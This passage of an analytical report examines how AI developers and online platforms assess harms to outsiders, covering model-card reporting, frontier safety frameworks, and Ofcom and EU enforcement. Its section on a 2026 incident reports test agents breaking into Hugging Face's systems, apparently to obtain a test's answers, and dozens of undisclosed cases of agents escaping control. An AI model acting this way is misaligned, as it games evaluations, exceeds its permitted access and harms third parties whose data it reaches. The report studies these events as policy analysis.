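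Lack of information does not justify every omission, though. The Government of Canada could make two changes without knowing anything about mines in Congo. It could put communities back into the four questions about harm to people by adding two words to each. It could also stop giving unknown answers the lowest score, perhaps by using the middle of the scale until the department finds out the answer.

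## Which harms do AI developers test for and report before release?

Companies that train large AI models mostly choose which questions their risk assessments answer, whereas Canadian departments have to answer questions written by someone else. Before releasing a model, a company runs tests, known as evaluations, and publishes some of the results in a report, often called a model card or system card. Businesses and officials tend to rely on these reports instead of repeating the tests.

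*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examines 186 reports that developers published between 2018 and September 2025 when they released foundation models, which are general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular job. It also covers 248 sources of later evaluations, 211 of them produced entirely by third parties.

The team scored each source from 0 to 3 for detail on seven kinds of social impact. For example, a report that didn't mention bias scored 0 for bias. One that stated only that the developer checks for bias scored 1, one that gave a result on a named test scored 2, and one that explained the test well enough for a reader to understand or repeat it scored 3. When two people scored the same item independently, they gave it the same score 85 percent of the time.

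Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64, but this comparison makes developers look somewhat worse than they are. A release report that leaves out energy use gets a zero for it, while a university team that studies only bias is scored only on bias. Of the 1,302 possible entries in the 186 release reports, 873 are zeros. The paper's figures imply that when developers did report something at release, they averaged about 1.7. They still gave less detail than third parties, but roughly half of the gap between the two averages comes from counting omissions as zeros.

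The silences are not evenly spread:

| Kind of impact | Release reports with any information | Average score of companies' release reports | Third-party results found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 0.97 | 1,388 |
| Financial cost of building and running the model | 46% | 0.51 | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 41% | 0.59 | 154 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 0.70 | 386 |
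| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 0.76 | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 0.30 | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 8% | 0.13 | 0 |

Sensitive content ranks first among the harms reported. A user who sees a chatbot produce a racist tirade can send a screenshot to a newspaper, with the company's name attached. Harms to labellers and moderators, whom most customers will never meet, rank last. The environment seems to score fairly well, but a report could earn a point for it just by naming the chips the developer used, since a reader could then try to estimate the energy use.

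Developers also differ a great deal. Google had the highest average, at 1.30, and Meta did best on the environment among the larger companies, at 2.75. Anthropic scored zero on the environment for all nine of its models. xAI, the maker of Grok, scored zero in every category, including sensitive content, for all three of its models, so the prospect of a scandal doesn't motivate every company.

### Reputation or missing methods?

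Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers. One, at a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that sensitive content was "heavily prioritized" and that bias, in the current political climate, was "something we downplay". Another interviewee said that companies worry about reputation and focus on toxic output because it fits their existing model of corporate risk, while bias and unequal performance have less to do with reputation. Selbst expected compliance staff to reshape their duties in a similar way.

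A more innocent explanation is that sensitive content is easier to measure. One interviewee made this point, and the third-party results support it. About half of the results published by independent evaluators were on sensitive content, even though these evaluators have no product to protect. That share should be treated with some caution, because one public ranking can supply results for dozens of models. Still, if developers were interested in sensitive content only because of their reputation, we wouldn't expect academics to share that interest.

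Environmental reporting is a better test of whether developers leave out harms because they lack methods to measure them, since some developers have shown that they can report on the environment. The average score for the environment was about 1.7 for models released in 2022, about 0.6 in 2023 and 2024, and 0.2 in the first nine months of 2025. Part of the fall could be due to a change in which developers were releasing models. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive models from the same developers and found that reporting on social impacts became less frequent and less detailed. Methods for measuring energy use were still available after 2022, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline.

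An interviewee from a for-profit developer gave a simpler reason. The environment has become a touchy subject, and companies that don't want to look bad "just don't report anything". Companies' concern for their reputation works against outsiders in this case. A company protects its reputation by testing a chatbot for racism, because it can fix the chatbot before release. It can't easily do anything about the electricity it has already used to train a model, so the easiest way to protect its reputation is not to publish the figure.

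Another obstacle is that a developer has to know where the electricity came from to convert energy use into emissions, and one interviewee complained that some suppliers of computing power won't reveal the zip code of their data centre. A third is that rivals may be able to work out from energy figures how much computing a model required.

Labour is harder to judge. The researchers agree that reliable methods are lacking, and they found no third-party results on the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders can test a released model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out how many people labelled its training data, in which countries and for what pay, unless the developer publishes this. Standards for fair treatment of such workers do exist, so developers that wanted to report on labour could start from those.

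The study shows what developers left out of their public reports, but a company may have assessed a harm, such as its emissions, without publishing the result. The researchers also didn't judge whether the evaluations were any good. A report that describes a useless test in full could score 3, while a careful company that publishes one line about its work would score 1. The scores are therefore good evidence of omission from published documents, but not evidence of understatement. The interviewees were few and came mostly from Europe and North America. Three members of the team work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets and whose own models averaged 0.43 in the study.

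### Policies against catastrophe

Reuel and colleagues excluded one group of evaluations that would have made developers look much better. In these evaluations, the largest developers test whether their models could help somebody make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, and whether the models could escape human control. Almost everyone harmed by these events would be an outsider. If companies only cared about harm that came back to them, we would expect them to neglect these risks, because a catastrophe could cost far more than even a very rich company could pay.

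Several AI developers have written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that describe which dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find one. These policies are the best counter-example to the claim that organisations ignore outsiders when they assess their own risks. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, before any law required one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

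Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adopts the right standard in principle, which is to assess costs and benefits "from the perspective of the world at large". That standard would require the tenant-screening company in the earlier example to count all of the applicants' losses. The policy also commits Anthropic to explain in regular risk reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. But Anthropic estimates both the benefits and the risks itself. The coal companies in British Columbia also assessed both, and their mines delivered about a third of the tax revenue the companies had promised.

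The frameworks don't usually estimate harm directly. They set thresholds for what a model can do. Anthropic has four:

- A model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- It could stand in for the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- People rely on it so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.
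- It could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because AI is doing the research.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. In each area it sets a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger and a "Critical" threshold for abilities that create a new kind of danger. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks. This difference shows how much depends on each company's choice of scope, though two companies that were both considering the public could reasonably disagree about whether to include cyberattacks.

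Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar plan, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on a new model. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The group then recommends releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice, with oversight from a board committee.

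At Anthropic, in-house experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a model crosses the threshold for automated research and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for a review at other times. The policy also requires Anthropic to share the complete report with at least 200 employees, who could object if the public version were misleading.

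These are all self-assessments, but they can produce results that are inconvenient for the developer. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Path to Astra*). That rating requires stronger safeguards while the model is still in development. OpenAI was also adding monitoring that would require about 20 percent more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A developer that always underrated harm to outsiders would not have done this, though OpenAI had just had a very public accident.

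The people who carry out the assessments may also lose influence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### What a careless rival changes

A company can lose customers to a rival if a safeguard slows it down, so the frameworks include clauses about competitors. These clauses can weaken the commitments in a way that is hard to criticise when looking at each company separately.

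OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

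The last condition stops OpenAI's safeguards from becoming the weakest, but it can still allow them to become much weaker. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95 percent of attempts at misuse and a rival's blocked 50 percent, OpenAI could let its rate drop to 51 percent and still be the more careful of the two, provided it met the other conditions.

Anthropic goes further in separating its own duties from those of the industry. In its first policy, it committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI recounts. The current policy sets out what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they can all show that they have contained the risk. Otherwise,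 it would consider pausing but doesn't promise to.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument about outsiders' welfare, because stopping regardless of what other developers do might not help them.

Every developer can also make this argument at the same time. Suppose the chance of a terrorist attack is 1 percent a year, and the release of any sufficiently capable model would raise it to 2 percent. Four companies each sell such a model. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because a terrorist would use one of the other three. Yet together they have doubled the risk. The owners of the 15 projects that polluted a river could each make the same argument by pointing to the other 14.

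Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. The company has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report. These commitments keep the harm on record but don't oblige anyone to reduce it.

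### How large does a catastrophe have to be?

AI developers' focus on the worst outcomes fits the United Nations principles, which put the most severe harms first, but the developers' lists stop there and leave out less severe harms.

OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger must also be plausible, measurable and new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021. Its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy. This last requirement excludes many slow harms, which the returned-share model predicts companies will neglect.

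A high severity threshold can exclude harms with a larger expected loss. A one in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $200 billion is an expected loss of $200 million a year. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a million people $500 each per year, the loss is $500 million a year, and it is certain. The developers' frameworks cover only the disaster. OpenAI says it has other safeguards for less severe harms, and Anthropic refers to its usage policy and its research on social effects. But the frameworks' rule for stopping a release applies only to the risks they list.

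In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks. It had tracked whether models could change people's beliefs, which could endanger elections. OpenAI decided that this risk did not fit its new definition of severe harm, and argued that the problem needed society-wide solutions. It continued to ban political manipulation and to investigate misuse of its products.

Legal requirements then led OpenAI to put a similar category back. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's and the EU's rules, covers harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This looks like the effect of regulation that the returned-share model predicts, though it is rather limited so far. OpenAI sets graded risk levels for the other three categories, but calls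 its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. As OpenAI applies it, the law covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The statute also counts serious injuries. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

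New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state later amended the act to follow California's law more closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by a model's reach and by its possible effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where those effects could spread widely. It sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code lists the same four categories as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, and developers who follow it should also look for other systemic risks. The Act is the only one of the three laws under which millions of small injuries to people's rights could, in principle, count. But developers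 look for these risks themselves, and they will probably spend most of their time on the four named categories.

California's thresholds apply to a "single incident", so harm spread across many incidents can fall below them even when the total is large. If a model helps to cause 100 separate accidents that kill 20 people each, it has contributed to 2,000 deaths, but no accident has killed more than 50 people. Similarly, if criminals use a model to take $2,000 from each of a million pensioners, the total is $2 billion, but each theft counts separately unless a court treats the whole campaign as one event.

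Several harms to outsiders described earlier also fall below California's threshold because they build up gradually or case by case, not in one large incident. Grok's users made about three million sexualised images one at a time, and a biased hiring tool rejects applicants one at a time. Turbines near a data centre affect each neighbour's sleep and breathing a little every day, and a labeller who looks at abusive pictures for a year may become ill without any incident.

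Lawmakers had reasons to limit the law to the most severe harms. Discrimination, fraud and pollution already have their own laws and regulators, while nobody was responsible for AI-assisted bioweapons. If developers had to report on every harm, readers might also overlook the few that could kill thousands. These are good arguments for a narrow law, provided that somebody assesses the other harms. Judging by their release reports, developers often don't, or at least don't publish the results.

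### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. The intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

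The harm to Hugging Face came from an evaluation, a step meant to protect outsiders. Hugging Face was not using the agents, and OpenAI had not released them. Most discussion of release reports assumes instead that outsiders are safe until a product comes out.

The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other datasets, models or applications that its customers use. The company also had to investigate an attack on its own systems. OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, its products or its services. Both accounts can be accurate if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but its statement then left out the Hugging Face customers whose data the agents had accessed.

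OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model with strong cyber abilities and enough autonomy might get around the measures that confine it, and that OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce other risks. It requires safeguards against this before a company-wide or other large-scale internal deployment of a model rated High. Its strictest rules during development apply only to models rated Critical, a rating OpenAI had not given any model in July.

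It is unclear whether OpenAI estimated the danger to other companies before it began the tests. Not doing so would have been an omission. If it did estimate the danger and thought a break-in very unlikely, it may have understated the risk or just been unlucky. A break-in that exposes five datasets also falls far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the framework counts as severe. A team could therefore follow the framework faithfully, decide that no severe harm was likely, and still cause a security breach at another company.

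California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading people about how carefully it worked.

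The state says in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control during tests, but had made only 27 public. The undisclosed incidents could have been trivial, or OpenAI could have used a broader definition when it answered the investigators. A court would need to see descriptions of the incidents to know whether the company had left out the worst ones.

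OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. If other laboratories do have the same problem, there is less reason to think OpenAI was unusually careless, but more outsiders are exposed.

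The case will affect how far a developer bears the consequences of this kind of harm. California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million users the company had misled about safety, the penalty would be $5 billion. The penalty would then depend on how many of its own users OpenAI had misled, and hardly at all on what its agents did to Hugging Face.

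## What did regulators find in online platforms' own risk assessments?

Regulators in the EU and the UK can demand large online platforms' risk assessments, compare them with other evidence and fine companies that did them badly. AI developers' release reports have had much less of this scrutiny, so platforms offer a better test of whether organisations rate harm fairly. The two groups overlap. The European Commission has now put ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the EU's rules for the largest platforms, which now cover 28 companies, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

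### Who the two laws protect

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, a company must assess the systemic risks that come from the design of its service, including its algorithms, and from how people use it. It must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, taking into account how severe and probable each risk is. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Article 35 then requires the company to reduce the risks it has identified, using measures that are reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to those risks. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

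Article 34 lists four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- damage to fundamental rights
- damage to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, children and people's physical or mental well-being

Many of these harms can fall on people who don't use the platform. A false rumour can change the result of an election, which affects even voters who never saw the rumour, and a violent man can use a social network to find a former partner who has no account. A company therefore can't leave people out of its assessment just because they don't use its platform.

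The UK's Online Safety Act is less clear on this point. Companies must assess how likely their users are to come across illegal content. They must also consider how likely criminals are to use the service for certain serious offences, and how much harm this could cause individuals. This second requirement can cover a woman whose intimate pictures appear on a site she has never visited. But Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) describes the companies' duties as considering risks to "UK users and children", which a compliance team could easily read more narrowly. Section 98 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) uses broader words for Ofcom's own research, which must assess harm to "individuals in the United Kingdom".

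British companies must rate the risk of each of 17 kinds of serious illegal content, such as terrorism and child sexual abuse material, as negligible, low, medium or high. They must also rate other illegal content as a group. If children are likely to use the service, the company also rates the risk that they will see legal but harmful material, such as posts that encourage self-harm. According to *What can we learn*, the law firm Wiggin's guide to the regulator's findings, Ofcom accepts "negligible" only if evidence shows that a harm is impossible or extremely unlikely on the service. If the evidence is inconclusive, the company should choose the higher level.

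The British rule gives a company some reason to investigate, because not knowing should earn it a worse rating. Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms does the opposite and gives unknown answers the lowest score.

### What Ofcom found in 104 records

In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 risk assessments from companies it supervises, 72 on illegal content in March and 32 on risks to children in July. They ran to more than 10,000 pages. Nicole Nolan, who works on risk management at Ofcom, gave this breakdown at an event described in Resolver's *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*. The law covers an estimated 100,000 sites, so Ofcom read assessments for only about one in a thousand. Wiggin notes that these were generally the largest or riskiest services.

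None of the services rated itself high-risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to WiredGov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector* (2025). The vast majority rated themselves low-risk, according to *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) by the Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide prevention charity set up after the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a great deal of such content online. The charity also found that only one illegal-content assessment reported a high risk of suicide offences, in which someone uses the service to encourage or help another person to take their own life. The charity counts 69 illegal-content and 34 children's assessments, while Ofcom counts 72 and 32, but the difference is too small to affect the result.

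A low rating may be right for some of these services. A file-sharing site with few young users might hardly ever show a child a post about self-harm. It is much harder to believe that no large social network deserved a high rating. The foundation cites a survey in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen suicide, self-harm, depression or eating-disorder content across six of the largest sites in the previous week. If the six sites were equally responsible, every teenager used all of them, and seeing such content on one site made it no more likely on another, about 6.5 percent of teenagers would see it on each site every week, or 65,000 on a site with a million teenage users.

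The foundation also reports that over 95 percent of the posts recommended to a 15-year-old's account on Instagram and TikTok contained harmful suicide, self-harm or intense depression content. This shows how much of this content the platforms can recommend to a teenager, but one profile is a poor guide to what most teenagers see.

Ofcom's later findings make a general pattern of low risk ratings difficult to defend. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*, 73 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds told Ofcom that they had seen at least one kind of harmful content within four weeks, most often on TikTok. At a House of Lords hearing in November 2026, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair cited Ofcom's finding that children's exposure had not changed significantly nine months after the new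 duties began. Ofcom's survey covers many kinds of content, so it can't show that any particular company's suicide rating was wrong.

The foundation accuses the platforms of systematically downplaying risk, but Nolan's account suggests that poor method explains at least some of the low ratings. Several companies had detected no cases of a harm and took this as evidence that the risk was low, though they may simply not have looked. Some grouped similar harms in their children's assessments and gave them lower scores than the separate harms deserved. Many listed their safety measures without showing that the measures worked. All of these mistakes lower the rating, and a company has little reason to correct a mistake that makes it look safer. It is therefore hard to tell poor method from self-interest, and both may have affected the same assessment.

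Ofcom found that companies often organised their assessments around their own terms of service instead of the categories in the law, according to Katten's *New Year New Risk Assessment*, another law firm's summary. As a result, many had little evidence about harms that their terms don't mention. Katten's examples are controlling or coercive behaviour, foreign interference and the proceeds of crime. Many victims of these harms are outsiders who don't use the service, such as an abused partner, a country's voters or someone whose stolen savings were moved through an online account. This looks like the omission that the returned-share model predicts, though such crimes are also unusually hard for a platform to spot. Ofcom also found that companies made too little use of complaints. Using them better would help users more than outsiders, who may not know that the platform is connected to their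 problem.

Some companies were more candid. Wiggin describes a video games company that had moderators and user controls but still rated its remaining risk of illegal hate speech as high, because the service was large and received many reports about voice chat. Ofcom cited this as good practice.

### Ofcom's response and the second year

Ofcom says it told 11 companies to do more work, and that all of them sent revised assessments or further information. It asked five companies to reconsider their risk levels. It also put one major social media company through "compliance remediation" with its enforcement team, which could lead to formal action. According to the foundation, that company had rated itself low-risk for every harm it analysed.

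The foundation considers Ofcom's response far too gentle. It argues that by questioning only five companies' ratings, Ofcom has tacitly endorsed the rest. That goes a little too far, since a regulator may doubt a rating but lack the evidence or staff to challenge it, though the companies could easily assume their ratings had been endorsed. The foundation also objects that Ofcom was relaxed about Meta using generative AI to write its assessments, provided they met the legal standard. In December 2025 the foundation wrote that Ofcom had yet to take enforcement action over clear breaches, but Katten reports action against two companies following the review.

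Accountability inside the companies was also weak, since 69 of the 104 assessments named no one responsible for them. This makes it hard to establish who approved a wrong rating and what they knew.

According to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme to monitor if services are meeting their children’s risk assessment*, the regulator sent legally binding requests to 30 companies for the second year. The requests cover 43 services and more than 70 assessments, with a deadline of 31 July 2026. Ofcom does not appear to have published its findings yet, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratings have risen.

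A smaller case suggests that pressure from a regulator can change how a company assesses and handles such harms. Two file-sharing services that Ofcom was investigating redirected their users to another one, Pixeldrain. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services*, Ofcom found that Pixeldrain's owner had not taken appropriate measures against child sexual abuse material. After Ofcom contacted the owner, the owner updated its risk assessment, reassessed the level of risk and began comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The children in such images are outsiders, and they gained this protection only after Ofcom intervened. This is a single example, but it fits what the returned-share model predicts when a harm starts to have consequences for the company.

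### Final decisions against Temu and AliExpress

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, has looked at fewer companies than Ofcom but in much more depth. Its cases are at very different stages:

| Company | Stage in early December 2026 | What the case is about | Who is mainly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temu | Final decision and €200 million fine | Underestimating the risk of illegal products | Shoppers |
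| AliExpress | Final decision and €550 million fine | Overestimating its ability to find and remove illegal products | Shoppers |
| TikTok | Preliminary finding, no fine | Failing to analyse how its feed repeats harmful themes | Users, especially young ones |
| X | Open investigation, no finding | Whether it assessed Grok properly before launch | People in the pictures, who may not use X |

Temu, an online marketplace, based its 2024 risk assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own products. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes how investigators checked the assessment using goods that an independent testing organisation had bought on the site as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. A high percentage of the baby toys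 were dangerous because they contained illegal levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could suffocate a child. Customs and product-safety authorities had also found high failure rates in the categories they tested.

The Commission concluded that Temu had seriously underestimated how often shoppers would come across illegal products, and had failed to assess properly whether its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread them. This is strong evidence of understatement, because the regulator could compare the company's assessment with physical tests. However, the tests covered only certain kinds of product and don't show what share of all products on Temu is unsafe.

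Temu called the fine disproportionate. In a statement carried by Moedani, it objected that the decision concerned its first assessment under the law and did not reflect its current systems. The objection is reasonable, since most companies will do better at their second or third attempt, but the Commission also relied on an interim assessment from 2025, and a marketplace should know to test some of its own products even on its first attempt. Temu had until 28 August 2026 to submit a plan to fix the problems. The Commission expected the plan to include a "state-of-the-art risk assessment" with effective checks on products and sellers, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026).

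AliExpress, which belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, received the larger fine on 20 July 2026. It had failed both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Vimal (2026), in *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods*, reports that AliExpress had not checked whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings and had overstated how well its detection and removal systems worked. The Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) also mentions the effects of AliExpress's recommendation and advertising systems, and flaws in how the company measured the problem. AliExpress had judged the scale of the problem from one partial metric.

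A removal rate that counts only the illegal listings a platform finds can greatly overstate the share it removes. Suppose a marketplace finds 100,000 illegal listings in a year, removes 95,000 of them, and never finds another 400,000. It can truthfully report that it removes 95 percent of the illegal listings it finds, but it has removed only 19 percent of the total. The company also has an incentive not to improve detection, because finding more of the missing listings could make its record look worse.

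AliExpress said that the decision was disproportionate and that it invests substantial resources in risk assessment and product safety (Jahangir, 2026, *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine*). It plans to appeal (Oelofse, 2026, *AliExpress hit with record EU fine*), so a court may still reduce the fine or overturn the findings.

Both companies overrated the safety of their platforms, but most of the people at risk were their customers. Outsiders can also be harmed, for instance if a faulty charger starts a fire that spreads to the flat next door. In its summary of the Temu case, the Commission refers only to harm to consumers, and says it considered the gravity of the breach, one of the factors in the fine, in terms of affected EU users. If later fines follow the same approach, harm to people outside the platform may add little to them.

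### TikTok's rating of its own feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok over its "For You" feed, which chooses videos based on what each user has watched and liked. A teenager who lingers on a few sad videos can then be shown many more. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* refers to videos about sadness, isolation and body image, which can be harmful when seen repeatedly. Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026).

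In its 2025 assessment, which Isola examined, TikTok acknowledges that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm people's well-being even when each video is allowed. But it rated that risk only as part of a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous stunts. It gave the whole category a medium-high severity and a "likely" probability, for an overall risk of medium-high before safeguards and medium after them. A reader can't tell from the combined rating whether TikTok considered repeated sad videos very dangerous and most of the other risks minor.

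TikTok's main safeguard is a system that tries to avoid showing a series of similar videos. To support the lower rating after safeguards, TikTok cited how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, this is evidence about a different problem. The safeguard deals with videos that are allowed to stay up, so the number of removals can't show whether users still get a series of similar videos. TikTok also measured how many people had adopted the tools for adjusting their own feeds, but not whether the tools helped.

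TikTok should have been able to provide far more informative evidence than a count of removals. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after the app had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Since the purpose of a control group is to measure what a change does, TikTok could have compared what these users saw with what other users saw.

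The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. According to Martin, they concluded that TikTok's system for varying the feed was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They have kept their exact methods secret so that platforms can't game them, but this secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to check their conclusions.

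TikTok can still see the evidence and challenge it. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), citing the news site The Record, reports that TikTok disputes the findings. But Martin's article in The Record says only that TikTok did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

### Why harm to users is not enough

Regulators choose companies they already have reason to worry about, so these cases don't show how often platforms understate risk. Ofcom's sample leaned towards large and risky services. The Commission had fined only three companies by July 2026, and its earlier €120 million fine against X was for other breaches, such as misleading verification badges. Investigators are also unlikely to spend two years on a company that has overstated its risks, so we would expect to see cases of understatement even if companies sometimes overstated them.

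The people harmed in the Temu, AliExpress and TikTok findings were mostly users, so the findings don't show a special neglect of outsiders. If anything, they suggest that being a user protects people less than one might hope. A parent who buys a toy can't see the chemicals in it and may never complain. A teenager who can't stop watching sad videos brings in advertising revenue. In both cases, the company bears little of the harm, even though it deals directly with the person harmed.

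Neither regulator has compared a platform's ratings of harm to outsiders with its ratings of losses to itself. Regulators mainly ask whether a rating was too low, not whether the company assessed risks to itself more carefully. Leaked figures on Meta's scam advertisements come somewhat closer to that comparison.

Regulators' priorities also influence what companies assess. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that child safety dominates this year's assessments, and that most companies now compare their work with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat, for example, added the risk that criminals will recruit children. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of national regulators, also prominently covers the protection of minors in its latest report on systemic risks. This attention mostly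 concerns children who use the platforms. Companies may be slower to assess the risk to children in other people's pictures if regulators ask about it less.

### Grok and the people in its pictures

X is the clearest case of harm to outsiders, because the people in Grok's pictures may never have used X or Grok. X had plenty of time to consider AI-generated pictures, since it has offered Grok on its platform since 2024, including an image generator, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). The assessment that X (2025) completed in August 2025 has separate sections on terrorist content, hate speech and child sexual abuse material. But Vergnolle found that none of X's annual assessments mentioned Grok, so the omission predates the photo-editing requests that caused the scandal in late 2025.

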